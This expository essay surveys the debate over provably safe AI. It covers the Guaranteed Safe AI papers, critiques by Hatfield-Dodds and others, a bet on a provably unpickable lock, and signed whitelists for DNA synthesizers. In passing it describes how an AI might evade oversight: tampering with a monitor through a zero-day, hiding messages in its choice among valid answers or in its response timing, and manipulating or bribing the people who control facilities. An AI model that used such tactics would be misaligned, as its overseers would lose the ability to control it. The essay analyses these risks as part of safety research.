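At level 0, the car has no explicit world model. At level 1, it has a neural simulator of traffic that nobody can inspect. At level 2, a learned system proposes causal models, and people check that it gives enough weight to models that scientists already trust. At level 3, experts audit the whole causal model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physics. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

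At level 1 for the specification, passengers rate rides by feel. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a rule written in plain English. Level 3 uses a hand-written formal rule about stopping distances. At level 4, the rule is still written in logic, but a neural network decides what counts as, for example, a pedestrian. The higher levels use, in order, specifications that AI assembles from parts people have audited, comprehensive hand-written specifications, and a complete account of what people want.

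A standard test course for the car would be a level 2 verifier. Level 4 is fuzzing, in which a tool generates inputs and uses the car's responses to choose harder ones. At level 5, the tool also uses the car's internal states. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever, but testing has to end before a car is released, so strong guarantees start only at level 8. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read, but the authors consider level 9 sufficient.

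The grades depend on the kind of evidence, not the amount. Testing on a standard course is level 2 whether it involves ten runs or ten billion, and a proof relative to a poor simulator is still level 9. Someone choosing between two cars assessed in these ways might reasonably prefer the tested one. The authors answer that all three components matter, and that designers can mix levels within one system, using strict models for sensors and looser ones for people. One early reader still complained that the paper was less a technical agenda than a restatement of the problem, with a list of properties that a safe system should have.

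### The stronger claim that proof is the only path

Eight months earlier, two of the core authors had gone further in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They wanted hardware that would run a program only with a proof that the program follows safety rules. They compared such hardware to a law of physics, because a program could no more break its rules than a machine could run for ever without energy.

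Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AGI may well find and exploit.

The first step is sound for a finite machine with a precise rule. In principle, one could check every state the machine can reach, and either some state breaks the rule or the completed check proves that none does. In practice, even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system can therefore be safe without anyone ever finding the proof, or have a flaw that no attacker ever finds. Like any proof about a machine, the argument also depends on an accurate model of the machine.

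Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated part of this. They allowed that infrastructure could be safe without a written proof, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. They considered passing an evaluation necessary but not sufficient, since tests can prove the presence of problems but not their absence. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said the same about program testing around 1970. The argument supports the claim that only a proof can guarantee safety, which is nearly true by definition, but it does not show that every other approach will fail.

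The 2024 paper dropped the claim that there was only one route. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that their approach might not be the only one even for quantitative guarantees. Researchers might, for example, extract a readable policy, the rules by which a trained AI chooses its actions, and prove things about that directly. Dalrymple and colleagues thought this would often be harder, because a policy can be more complex than the environment it acts in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays it well. The paper also left open how developers produce the AI, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro had expected that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. Both men co-authored the milder 2024 paper, so co-authorship of it is a poor measure of how strongly someone believes in proof.

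### The first replies on LessWrong

The paper reached alignment researchers partly through LessWrong, a discussion forum. The forum's *Guaranteed Safe AI* page lists two announcements of the paper, one by Skalse and one by Gunnar Zarncke, which drew 30 comments in total. The most searching objection used an example that Fabien Roger, an empirical alignment researcher, had raised about an earlier plan of Dalrymple's.

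Roger imagined a screen meant to show which Python program is running on his computer. An AI submits code that tampers with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw the defenders do not yet know about. He asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day in advance, or whether all the software and hardware would need formal verification. A third possibility was a cautious model that flags a possible zero-day as soon as the code does anything unusual.

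A commenter under Zarncke's post argued that caution would not make the plan work. If the world model cannot distinguish an exploit from safe code, it has to treat all code as a possible exploit, and nobody can ever run anything. If it can, it probably needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI it is checking. Roger passed on an anecdote that suggests how hard the distinction can be. In 1987 James Gosler hid malicious code in an application of only 3,000 lines, and none of the US National Security Agency analysts who examined the application found it. Roger himself doubted that we can learn much about attack and defence today from such an old story.

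Skalse replied that a world model needs to predict only what matters for the specification. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure without modelling its users, and engineers show that a bridge will survive an earthquake without modelling the climate. The sceptic answered that people can already check such cases with ordinary tools, and that in the new cases harm can arise in any way, so predicting it is about as hard as predicting everything. Skalse's counterexample was a detailed model of the human body, which could show that a chemical is safe to swallow without covering most other subjects.

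He also described how a guarantee might work for a chess program that must not lose within n moves. Testers could have people play against it and fix whatever weaknesses they find, but other winning strategies might remain. They could instead train a second network to predict the rules of chess, estimate how often it is wrong, and prove that the program cannot lose within n moves under the predicted rules. If a real game contradicted the prediction, the operators would switch the program off. This is better than testing alone, because the rules are easier to learn than good play. But the estimated error rate comes from tests, and Skalse acknowledged that the program might steer towards the second network's errors. When the world model is learned, the guarantee therefore relies on testing that model instead of the AI.

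Roger's second option, verifying the computer itself, is the best reply to his example. If the operating system provably prevents one program from interfering with another, the world model does not need a list of unknown flaws. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed rebuilding infrastructure in this way. However, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. The reply also fails where people cannot rebuild what they want to protect, such as a human body or a political system, so the sceptic's objection mostly still holds in those cases.

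A separate exchange under Skalse's post concerned the drawbacks of caution. Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, agreed that the most likely failure was an AI that does nothing, but thought people could still specify some valuable tasks, such as robots that install solar panels without harming animals and talk to people only from a fixed script. Joe Collman still suspected that most ways of keeping catastrophes, as a specification defines them, below one per millennium would be highly undesirable, because no specification captures everything people care about.

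The sceptic who took up Roger's example also thought that Bengio's probabilities over theories would add little, because the hard part is finding out whether a theory inside the network predicts harm. This problem is known as eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Skalse said that he had been very sceptical of such methods until he discussed them with Bengio. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) later proposed marking verified facts in the training data differently from claims that people have made, so that users can ask the AI what it believes rather than what a person would say. He was trying to meet the objection by changing how the AI is trained, as one might expect from a deep-learning researcher.

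Roger's other comments suggest that his doubts don't come from a lax attitude to evidence. After reading a book on risk management, he became less sympathetic to AI companies that offer no quantitative risk estimates, and the position paper demands something close to such estimates. He also wanted people to call a risk of catastrophe "acceptable" only if it was below 1 per cent, and ideally below 0.1 per cent. Another book, on the history of science, made him more sympathetic to colleagues who would settle disputes about AI by experiment. He agrees with the paper on the need for numbers but disagrees on whether a formal world model can supply them.

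## Critics trained in software verification, and the bet on a provable lock

In the best-known public exchange about provable AI safety, the participants' backgrounds are nearly the reverse of what we would expect if training in proofs made people favour it. The critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, builds tools that find errors in software and spent much of a doctorate on how such tools relate to formal verification. Steve Omohundro, who answered him at length, trained as a physicist, and Ben Goldhaber, who accepted a bet with Hatfield-Dodds, did not come from formal methods either.

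### Hypothesis and the four levels

In his 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected to papers that he thought claimed too much for formal verification. He told the audience that he liked it and wanted it in a portfolio of methods. He worked for the AI company Anthropic but said he was speaking only for himself.

His work covers both testing and proof. He maintained Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python that, by his estimate, about a million developers use. It searches for failing inputs mostly at random, but it can also pass some programs to a solver that uses logic to look for a proof or a counterexample.

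In the talk he described four levels: properties, specification, implementation and reality. In the absolute-value example, the rule that the result is never negative is only a property. The specification, as he uses the word, describes what the system does in full, which is to return x if x is zero or more and −x otherwise. The Java code is the implementation, and the chip that runs it belongs to reality.

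Errors can enter between any two neighbouring levels. Over unlimited integers the full rule has the property, but Java's code breaks the rule for one input. Code that followed the rule everywhere could still give a wrong answer on a faulty chip. Hatfield-Dodds said each of these gaps is a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method. Hypothesis avoids one of them by checking properties directly against the code, so nobody has to write the full specification. Its tests also run on a real machine, so they exercise the compiler and the chip, which a proof usually assumes to be correct. But the programmer learns nothing certain about inputs Hypothesis did not try.

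A suspicious reader could point to two interests that might bias him. Dalrymple and colleagues rank property-based testing low on their scale for verifiers, and a strict demand for proof would stop Anthropic from selling its AI systems. These interests do not make his arguments wrong, and he later offered to bet $10,000 of his own money on one of those arguments.

### His objections and Omohundro's replies

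Hatfield-Dodds began with the weights of neural networks. Even a small model has a few billion, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the weights as real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. So a proof that adding 1 always produces a larger number, though correct for real numbers, doesn't hold for a computer using this format.

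Omohundro and Ammann both largely accepted this, but replied that GSAI relies on a gatekeeper and does not try to verify the weights of large models. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* added that a world model might contain some small neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds was discussing several separate arguments for formal verification, and mentioned the GSAI paper only when he turned to world models.

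He argued there that the GSAI architecture moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling. This means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. He cited Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA-synthesis machines should require a proof of safety, and thought that meeting that requirement would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

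Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems that are easy to model, so they do not have to model the world as they find it. Chip designers follow circuit layout rules, and the behaviour of a chip that obeys them matches its digital description. For security, the designer also needs a model of the attacker. Omohundro argued that proofs about the software are enough if attackers can reach a device only through its intended digital channels, but that the proofs have to cover the device's physics if attackers can tamper with the device itself.

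One of Omohundro's own examples, from the discussion under *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a post that lists projects for the field, weakens this reply. In the digital model of a memory chip, a stored bit changes only when a program writes to it. But most memory chips are vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some rows of memory repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker needs only software, so an attack through the digital channels can break the digital model. Omohundro concluded that a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Such a model may be possible for a chip, because its makers control its design, but the example supports Hatfield-Dodds's claim that much of the difficulty lies in the model.

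Threat modelling has the same difficulty, because a list of threats is itself an informal model of the world. The dispute is about when making the model formal is worth the effort. It probably is when many systems can share one model, or when an opponent will search for whatever the model leaves out. It is less worthwhile when the model is mostly guesswork, because the proof then adds precision to the part of the argument that was already the most reliable.

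Hatfield-Dodds's remaining objection was to plans to have AI write verified software tools instead of building generally capable AI. He broadly favoured verified tools but denied that they could replace work on AI safety. He argued that explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using learned systems for them, and someone has to deal with the risks. He also thought that a powerful tool would not remain a tool. A user can ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot, and a short program that carries out the commands and repeats the question turns the tool into an agent. He thought this loop was the only general difference between tools and agents.

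Omohundro answered that nobody needs an AI with its own goals and the freedom to pursue them. People could give a powerful AI formal problems and get back solutions with proofs, and he expected this to work just as well for any problem they want solved. He agreed that a tool is easy to convert into an agent, and said his work was about that danger. If robots and laboratory machines refuse any command that lacks a valid safety proof, an attacker gains little by putting the tool in a loop to make it an agent. He also acknowledged that even models small enough for a phone might soon be able to cause harm. Governments could regulate a few enormous data centres, but if dangerous models run everywhere, the proof checks would have to be everywhere too.

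Much of the exchange compares what people should do with what they will do. In the discussion of the project list, Omohundro wrote that an AI that cannot prove its actions safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Both statements can be true. Omohundro mainly argues that powerful AI will exploit any system without a proof, but this does not show that anyone can obtain the proofs. If proofs are necessary but unobtainable, nobody should deploy the AI, which is a different policy from funding GSAI.

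### Narrow claims and wide claims

Hatfield-Dodds later complained, in a short comment under Ammann's post, that advocates change the programme's scope to suit the argument. When they discuss whether it can work, he wrote, they restrict it to closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language. When they explain why it matters, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He added that they present the programme as an addition to current practice while calling that practice irresponsible. He allowed that different advocates often make the different claims, so individual advocates may not be contradicting themselves.

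Tegmark made the wide claim in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with nearly the same title as the project list. He named engineered pandemics and hacked nuclear launch codes as examples of what must be prevented, and said that the harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Ammann's post contains both a wide claim and a much narrower one about suitable uses. She aims the programme at AI that might manipulate people, escape its developers' control or do research by itself, but she says the programme works best in domains that science understands well.

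Her two statements are compatible if operators keep the dangerous AI contained and let it affect the world only through narrow, verified channels, as she proposes. She expects wide coverage to come from many narrow applications, all produced by the same workflow. On this reading, the complaint becomes a question about how much of the work people want from advanced AI could pass through such channels, rather than about consistency. She gives no figure for this in her post.

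Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware", a term for software that people announce but never deliver. Goldhaber agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought the label unfair. The position paper was less than a year old, the British research agency ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests, and no GSAI researcher that he knew of had promised major results for 2024. Several GSAI researchers wanted to do conceptual work first and wait for AI to make the proofs easier to produce.

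Another of Hatfield-Dodds's points was weaker. He praised the plan to monitor AI systems after deployment but said that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. A GSAI guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it still is, so believing in the guarantee doesn't make monitoring pointless. His point works better as an objection to the word "guaranteed".

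He attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted and turned down an offer to co-author it. He strongly supported the research as one part of a diverse portfolio, but found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches". He held that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and institutions around it, and he doubted that anyone could write an adequate world model and specification. As an exercise, he suggested trying to write them for a biology laboratory, where the rules would have to block dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies both gene editing and protection against pandemics.

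He preferred to extend current techniques with both experiments and formal verification, depending on what works in practice. In the comment under Ammann's post, he quoted the Royal Society's motto, "Nullius in verba" (roughly, "take nobody's word for it"). He wanted a demonstration and said that papers and posts would not persuade him, however detailed they were, whereas Omohundro argued mostly from principle. He knows verification well, but he judges evidence in a way that machine-learning researchers would recognise.

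### A program synthesiser, a cryptographer and a supporter who agrees

The commenter who sided with Hatfield-Dodds after doing part of a doctorate in program synthesis is probably Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. According to *Rohin Shah*, a profile by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, he started his doctorate in program synthesis and joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. Nothing in the profile suggests that he left program synthesis because proofs had disappointed him.

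Ammann had said that GSAI was meant for AI that might exploit human psychology, but the commenter strongly expected it to fail with such AI. The commenter thought that if supporters were really proposing not to build such AI, they should say so. If they were proposing to use such AI only where people can prove that an answer is both correct and unique, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work that would allow.

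Uniqueness matters because an AI can hide a message in its choice between correct answers. If 1,024 (2¹⁰) solutions meet the specification, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. If a proof shows that only one solution exists, the AI can either give it or decline, which carries at most one bit. Ammann proposed such proofs as a defence against hidden messages, with a looser limit on the information in the choice as a fallback. Most practical tasks, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, have many acceptable answers. A tie-breaking rule, such as taking the shortest program, can leave only one, but then someone has to prove that no shorter program would do.

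Another commenter tried to build the over-approximation of human psychology that the first had asked for. They assumed that no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, and proposed letting the AI communicate at most one bit per use and stopping before the Nth use. This has the right logical form because it requires no theory of how people think. But the commenter also pointed out that nobody knows a good value for N, and that the AI could leak more information through its response time or energy use.

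If the first commenter is Shah, his expectations about how AI will behave may also explain his position, along with his training. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from 2019, he gave an extremely rough 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. The estimate is seven years old, and he may have changed it. Omohundro expects powerful AI to find and exploit every flaw. People who expect such an opponent need proofs that cover every case, while people who think it unlikely can tolerate some rare flaws. Two people who agree entirely about what proofs can do can therefore still disagree about whether they are needed, because they expect AI to behave differently.

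The best-informed doubts about security proofs came from Wei Dai, a programmer known for the cryptographic library Crypto++. In the discussion of the project list, he quoted his *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). He feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their formal definition of safety. He wrote that both kinds of mistake were common in cryptography even after decades of research. He added that his experience was more than ten years old and invited people with newer experience to correct him.

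The history of OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption, illustrates the first kind. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it with a security argument in 1994, and it became part of widely used standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument. Other cryptographers soon repaired the argument for RSA, the encryption system mainly used with OAEP, so the gap did not make the product insecure. Machine-checked proofs largely remove the risk of such gaps, but they don't protect against a wrong definition.

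To show how a definition of security can be wrong, Dai described a man who builds an impregnable fortress to protect his property. A hostile AI then persuades him to give up his goals with a convincing but mistaken argument. It is hard to call him secure, even though nobody has broken through the walls. Dai concluded that a sufficiently general definition of security requires an understanding of people's goals. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to secure infrastructure before addressing questions about human values.

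Dai also raised the scope complaint months before Hatfield-Dodds did, in an exchange with a single advocate, Omohundro. Goldhaber and Omohundro had opened their post with forecasts of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029. When Dai asked about social systems, Omohundro talked about proving that mechanisms such as prediction markets and voting rules were correctly implemented. Dai found this more feasible but thought it would not protect against AI-designed bioweapons. Omohundro replied that these modest aims were a first stage, because more ambitious solutions depend on unbreakable hardware and correct software. Dai then asked whether Omohundro had talked to any formal-methods experts who thought it feasible to define the relevant attacks and defences soon, implying that training in formal methods does not guarantee enthusiasm.

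Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about GSAI, accepted most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk but still works on GSAI. In a comment under Ammann's post, he explained that the talk did not address the questions his own view depends on. He thinks that guarantees for each component, and for the connections between components, can confine errors to two gaps, one between the world and the world model and the other between the world and the specification. He regards the engineering as straightforward, and he thinks narrowing the specification gap is an easier conceptual problem than those elsewhere in AI safety.

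Dougherty sees GSAI as a few slices of Swiss cheese, safety engineering's standard image for a stack of imperfect defences whose holes do not line up. He admitted that this makes "guaranteed safe" a misleading name. Ammann replied that she did not think of GSAI this way, so the two supporters disagree about what they are promising. Dougherty agrees with Hatfield-Dodds, a leading critic, on most of the technical limits. They differ on which problems are worth working on, which is a matter of research taste.

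### The terms of the lock bet

Goldhaber and Omohundro listed 14 projects, and the eighth was a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds found most of the list too vague to judge but offered to bet against two items. One was a formally specified library of machine-learning methods with useful bounds on their behaviour. He thought the irregular arithmetic of graphics processors would prevent this. The other was the lock, which he called "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined to bet, saying he had claimed only that the projects should happen. Goldhaber accepted the bet on the lock.

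A lock is a good test because proving it secure requires every part of the GSAI architecture on a small scale, without anyone having to formalise human psychology or an ecosystem. The world model describes how pieces of metal move, the specification forbids opening without the right key, and the proof shows that the lock meets the specification if the model is correct. Skilled lock pickers can then try to show that the model or the specification was wrong.

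An ordinary lock has a row of spring-loaded pins, and the right key lifts each one to the right height. A lock with five pins and six possible heights for each has 6⁵, or 7,776, possible keys. But small imperfections in the metal let a picker feel when a single pin is in place and solve the pins one at a time, in at most 5 × 6, or 30, attempts. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that someone at the keyhole learns nothing about the correct pattern. A proof would have to show that no movement, force or vibration carries that information back to the keyhole.

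Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds agreed on these outcomes:

| Date | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or makers have produced fewer than three matching copies | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, and all have failed | Goldhaber wins |
| End of 2027 | Someone has picked the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
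| End of 2027 | Nobody has made a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock | Neutral, and each man gives half his stake to charity |

Goldhaber at first objected to the requirement for three copies, because he thought even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock someone can make only once is not practical, and that a challenge would need spares in case a part bent, and Goldhaber accepted the requirement. The design must also allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the pickers must be able to study it in advance. The two men had agreed on these conditions by 14 October 2024. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. They chose Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, as arbiter, and he said he would probably follow the team's majority vote because he knew little about the field.

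The bettors did not settle what counts as picking. One commenter asked about a custom device that does no damage but works in a way no locksmith would expect, and joked that a robot arm taking the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket should presumably not count. Another asked about an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. A third argued that defining "picking" was a large part of verifying the lock, so the bettors should not do it in advance. On that view, the arbiter should judge later whether the definition used in the proof was adequate.

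The terms of the bet show how easily a definition can leave something out. They require only a thousand keys, so a machine that tried one every five seconds would get through all of them in less than an hour and a half, even if the lock leaked no information. Whether that counts as picking depends on the definition, and a proof that no information leaks would not rule out the attack. Designers can add more keys or a mechanism that slows repeated attempts, but they have to think of the attack first. Hatfield-Dodds had given this gap between what people want and what they specify as one of his reasons for doubt.

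### What the odds and a lapse would show

If p is the probability that Goldhaber wins, and neutral results are ignored, his expected gain in dollars is 10,000p − 1,000(1 − p), or 11,000p − 1,000. This is zero when p is 1/11, about 9.1 per cent. The bet favours Goldhaber above that probability and Hatfield-Dodds below it. A neutral result would cost Goldhaber $500 instead of $1,000, so a 10 per cent chance of one lowers the threshold to about 8.6 per cent.

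The bet is therefore weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than its large stake suggests. Goldhaber could rationally accept it even if he thought he had only a 10 per cent chance of winning. If Hatfield-Dodds put that chance at 8 per cent, both would expect to gain, although they hardly disagreed.

By April 2025 Goldhaber had reported that his probability was below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital engineering to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI assistance alone might get. His estimate could have been on either side of the break-even point. At 9.5 per cent he would still expect to gain about $45, while at 5 per cent he would expect to lose $450. Either way, a supporter of the programme had publicly moved towards the critic's forecast, which somewhat weakened his own side's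 argument.

Nobody has reported a verified lock or a settlement in the thread where the two men made the bet. They could have missed a project elsewhere, but with less than four weeks of 2026 left, a verified design with three matching copies is very unlikely to appear in time. If none does, Hatfield-Dodds will win without anyone having tried to pick such a lock.

Such a result would support his doubts about whether the programme can deliver, because its supporters proposed the lock themselves and more than two years would have passed without a public attempt that met the terms. It would also count somewhat against the idea that theorem proving was the main obstacle. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level in about two years. AI reached that level on time, but no lock followed. A commenter on their post had predicted that the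 slow parts would be changing people's behaviour and rebuilding physical infrastructure.

But a lapse would be weak evidence about whether a provably unpickable lock is possible. Goldhaber's chance of winning is roughly the chance that someone makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A 9 per cent chance of winning could therefore describe a neglected but promising idea, with a 10 per cent chance of an attempt and a 90 per cent chance of success, or a popular idea that probably won't work, with those figures reversed. If nobody tries, that mainly lowers the estimated chance of an attempt, which is the reason Goldhaber gave for lowering his estimate. It is evidence against feasibility only to the extent that capable engineers looked at the problem and decided it was too hard.

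In his first message, Hatfield-Dodds had said he was willing to discuss a way round this, in which the bet would count only if someone had registered an attempt by publicly committing to build the lock. The final terms left that condition out.

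## The DNA synthesizer example: can proofs cover the physical world?

A lock is fairly easy to model because it consists of a few pieces of metal. A DNA synthesizer builds DNA in whatever sequence its user enters, and its danger is harder to model because it depends on what that DNA does inside living bodies. Supporters and critics of provable safety have argued about these machines since 2023, and they disagree even about what the original proposal was.

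### What the 2023 paper proposed

Tegmark and Omohundro discussed a scenario in which terrorists use AI to create a deadly virus, and listed the stages at which provably safe infrastructure would stop the attack. At the two stages that concern DNA, an AI that designs biochemicals would release only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

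They did not specify whether the proof would show that the machine obeys certain rules or that the DNA cannot hurt anyone. Let M be the sequences the machine will make, A the sequences some authority has approved, and H the harmless ones. People want everything in M to be in H. One way to show this is to show that M lies within A and that A lies within H. The first claim is about a machine and its software, while the second is about biology.

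Other passages in the paper support both readings. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before allowing it. One check they named, a cryptographic signature, involves no biology. They also wrote that work on provable safety need not wait for a formal version of "Don't harm humans", because easily specified goals such as computer security matter too. But they held that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and that anyone who wants an AI that never invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey that requirement. Proving this would require a formal definition of a bioweapon. They did not mention a list of approved sequences.

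### Dickson's objection and the Mars lander

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson took the proposal to be about the DNA itself. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, he wrote, someone would have to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years. When Ammann wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she considered Dickson's essay one of the two most substantive critiques she knew of.

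He compared this with a leading simulation from 2022, in which researchers at the University of Illinois modelled 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. By his figure, a human body has 36 trillion cells. A year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes, so simulating every cell for a year would take nearly 10¹⁸ single-cell simulations of that length, and human cells are much larger than the one in the study. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers had spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

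Dickson used the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the limits of existing proofs. By his account, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. Their proofs did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software. He reported that about half of all Mars missions had failed and that software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. If each failure has a single cause, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 per cent to 40.

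The rover example shows what engineers usually prove, but it does not show that a successful landing is impossible to prove, because nobody had tried. A commenter under the essay offered ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, as a counterexample. In 2015, researchers published a formal verification of the system that covered both the aircraft's movement and the software's advice. Another commenter read that work and found that it dealt with a simplified part of the problem and assumed that aircraft follow the advice and have no mechanical faults. Proofs can therefore cover some physical behaviour, but the movement of a few aircraft is much easier to describe than an infection.

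In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also read the proposal as a claim about DNA, saying that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to verify formally that their DNA is safe for humans. This merges the two items on their list, since they had used the words "safe for humans" only about the AI that designs biochemicals. His estimate of a thousand years of progress in microbiology expressed how much is unknown and was not a forecast. He said that about 40 per cent of RNA was unidentified, that researchers had recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason, and that the proof would also require quantum chemistry. These gaps would prevent an exact prediction, but a machine could refuse every unapproved sequence without anyone filling them.

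### Omohundro's approved list

Omohundro says he meant a machine of that kind. In a comment under Ammann's post, he said that he and Tegmark had assumed a whitelist of sequences that a body such as a biosafety board had already approved, and had not proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. He had given Dickson a similar answer in 2024, suggesting that an authority could cryptographically sign each safe sequence and that machines should make only sequences with a valid signature.

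The authority would compute the signature from the sequence and a secret key. The machine would check it with a matching public key, and the check would fail if anyone had changed even one letter of the sequence. Omohundro wanted to build this check into hardware like Apple's Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone's chip that protects its keys. If sensors detected tampering, the hardware would erase its keys and the machine would stop working.

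The proof would show only that M lies within A, so its world model would contain no viruses, cells or bodies. Even this modest claim depends on physical behaviour, because DNA synthesis makes occasional errors. If each letter has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, most copies of a 1,000-letter sequence will contain at least one error and, strictly speaking, will not be on the list. Either the specification would have to cover only what the controller requests, or someone would have to decide which errors are harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro listed the general problem of bounding the difference between a device and its mathematical description as open research, and named DNA synthesizers as one example.

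The guarantee also assumes that the signing key stays secret, that the sensors detect every kind of tampering, and that no unrestricted machine is available elsewhere. Dickson asked how buyers could know that their machine matches the one the proof describes and has no defect or hidden backdoor. Ammann replied that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a device, but agreed that people would also have to trust the hardware.

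Above all, the board has to be right, because no proof shows that A lies within H. Tegmark and Omohundro warned that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people who control dangerous facilities, and they wanted provable contracts to reduce that risk. But a biosafety board is also a small group of people, so the same risk applies to it. A contract could require several boards to sign, which would make bribery harder but would not make their biological judgements more accurate.

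An approved list would delay much harmless research. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 letters, and biologists routinely order sequences that nobody has made before, each of which would have to wait for approval. Omohundro accepted this delay, arguing that whoever creates a system must show that it is safe, and suggested that a regulatory committee could sign sequences for new research.

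By contrast, existing screening systems usually compare orders with a list of known hazards and allow the rest. This lets research continue but can miss unlisted hazards, a weakness that AI protein design tools have made more serious. Microsoft Research described a project, published in *Science* in October 2025, that strengthened screening against such tools with a response modelled on cybersecurity. The project improved protection without proving that any sequence was harmless.

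Formal methods have already been useful for checking the systems around such lists. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) presents the first formal analysis of the two main protocols in SecureDNA, a system that screens DNA orders, and reports logical weaknesses. It also cites a 1978 login protocol whose flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, until Gavin Lowe found it with an analysis tool. Both cases support Omohundro's view that people are bad at checking security designs by eye. But this kind of analysis examines messages and keys, so it cannot show whether a database lists the right sequences.

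### Can a model be safe without being exact?

Omohundro also disputed Dickson's claim that science lacks the necessary rules. He argued that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience, though not extremes such as black holes. One commenter offered to bet against this. Another, who had worked on molecular simulations, defended Omohundro's account of the physics but said he probably agreed with the sceptics about formal verification. Dickson's objection holds even if the known laws are complete, because knowing them does not mean that anyone can calculate their consequences for a cell.

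Omohundro's better answer was that a proof does not always need a simulation. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys ma = −kx, where m is the weight's mass, a its acceleration, k the spring's stiffness and x the weight's distance from its resting point. The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the weight's velocity. E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero because ma = −kx, so the energy stays constant. The term ½kx² can never exceed E, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and at most 2 joules of energy, the limit is 20 centimetres, however long the weight keeps moving.

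This proof needs only an upper limit on the energy, not the weight's exact starting position, so it answers Dickson's point about starting data, at least for springs. Ammann argued more generally that a model that allows for uncertainty can do without complete initial data if the aim is to keep some quantity below a limit. Finding such a quantity is difficult. One critic thought it highly unlikely that complex systems built from neural networks have any equally neat simplification, and infection has no known equivalent of the spring's energy.

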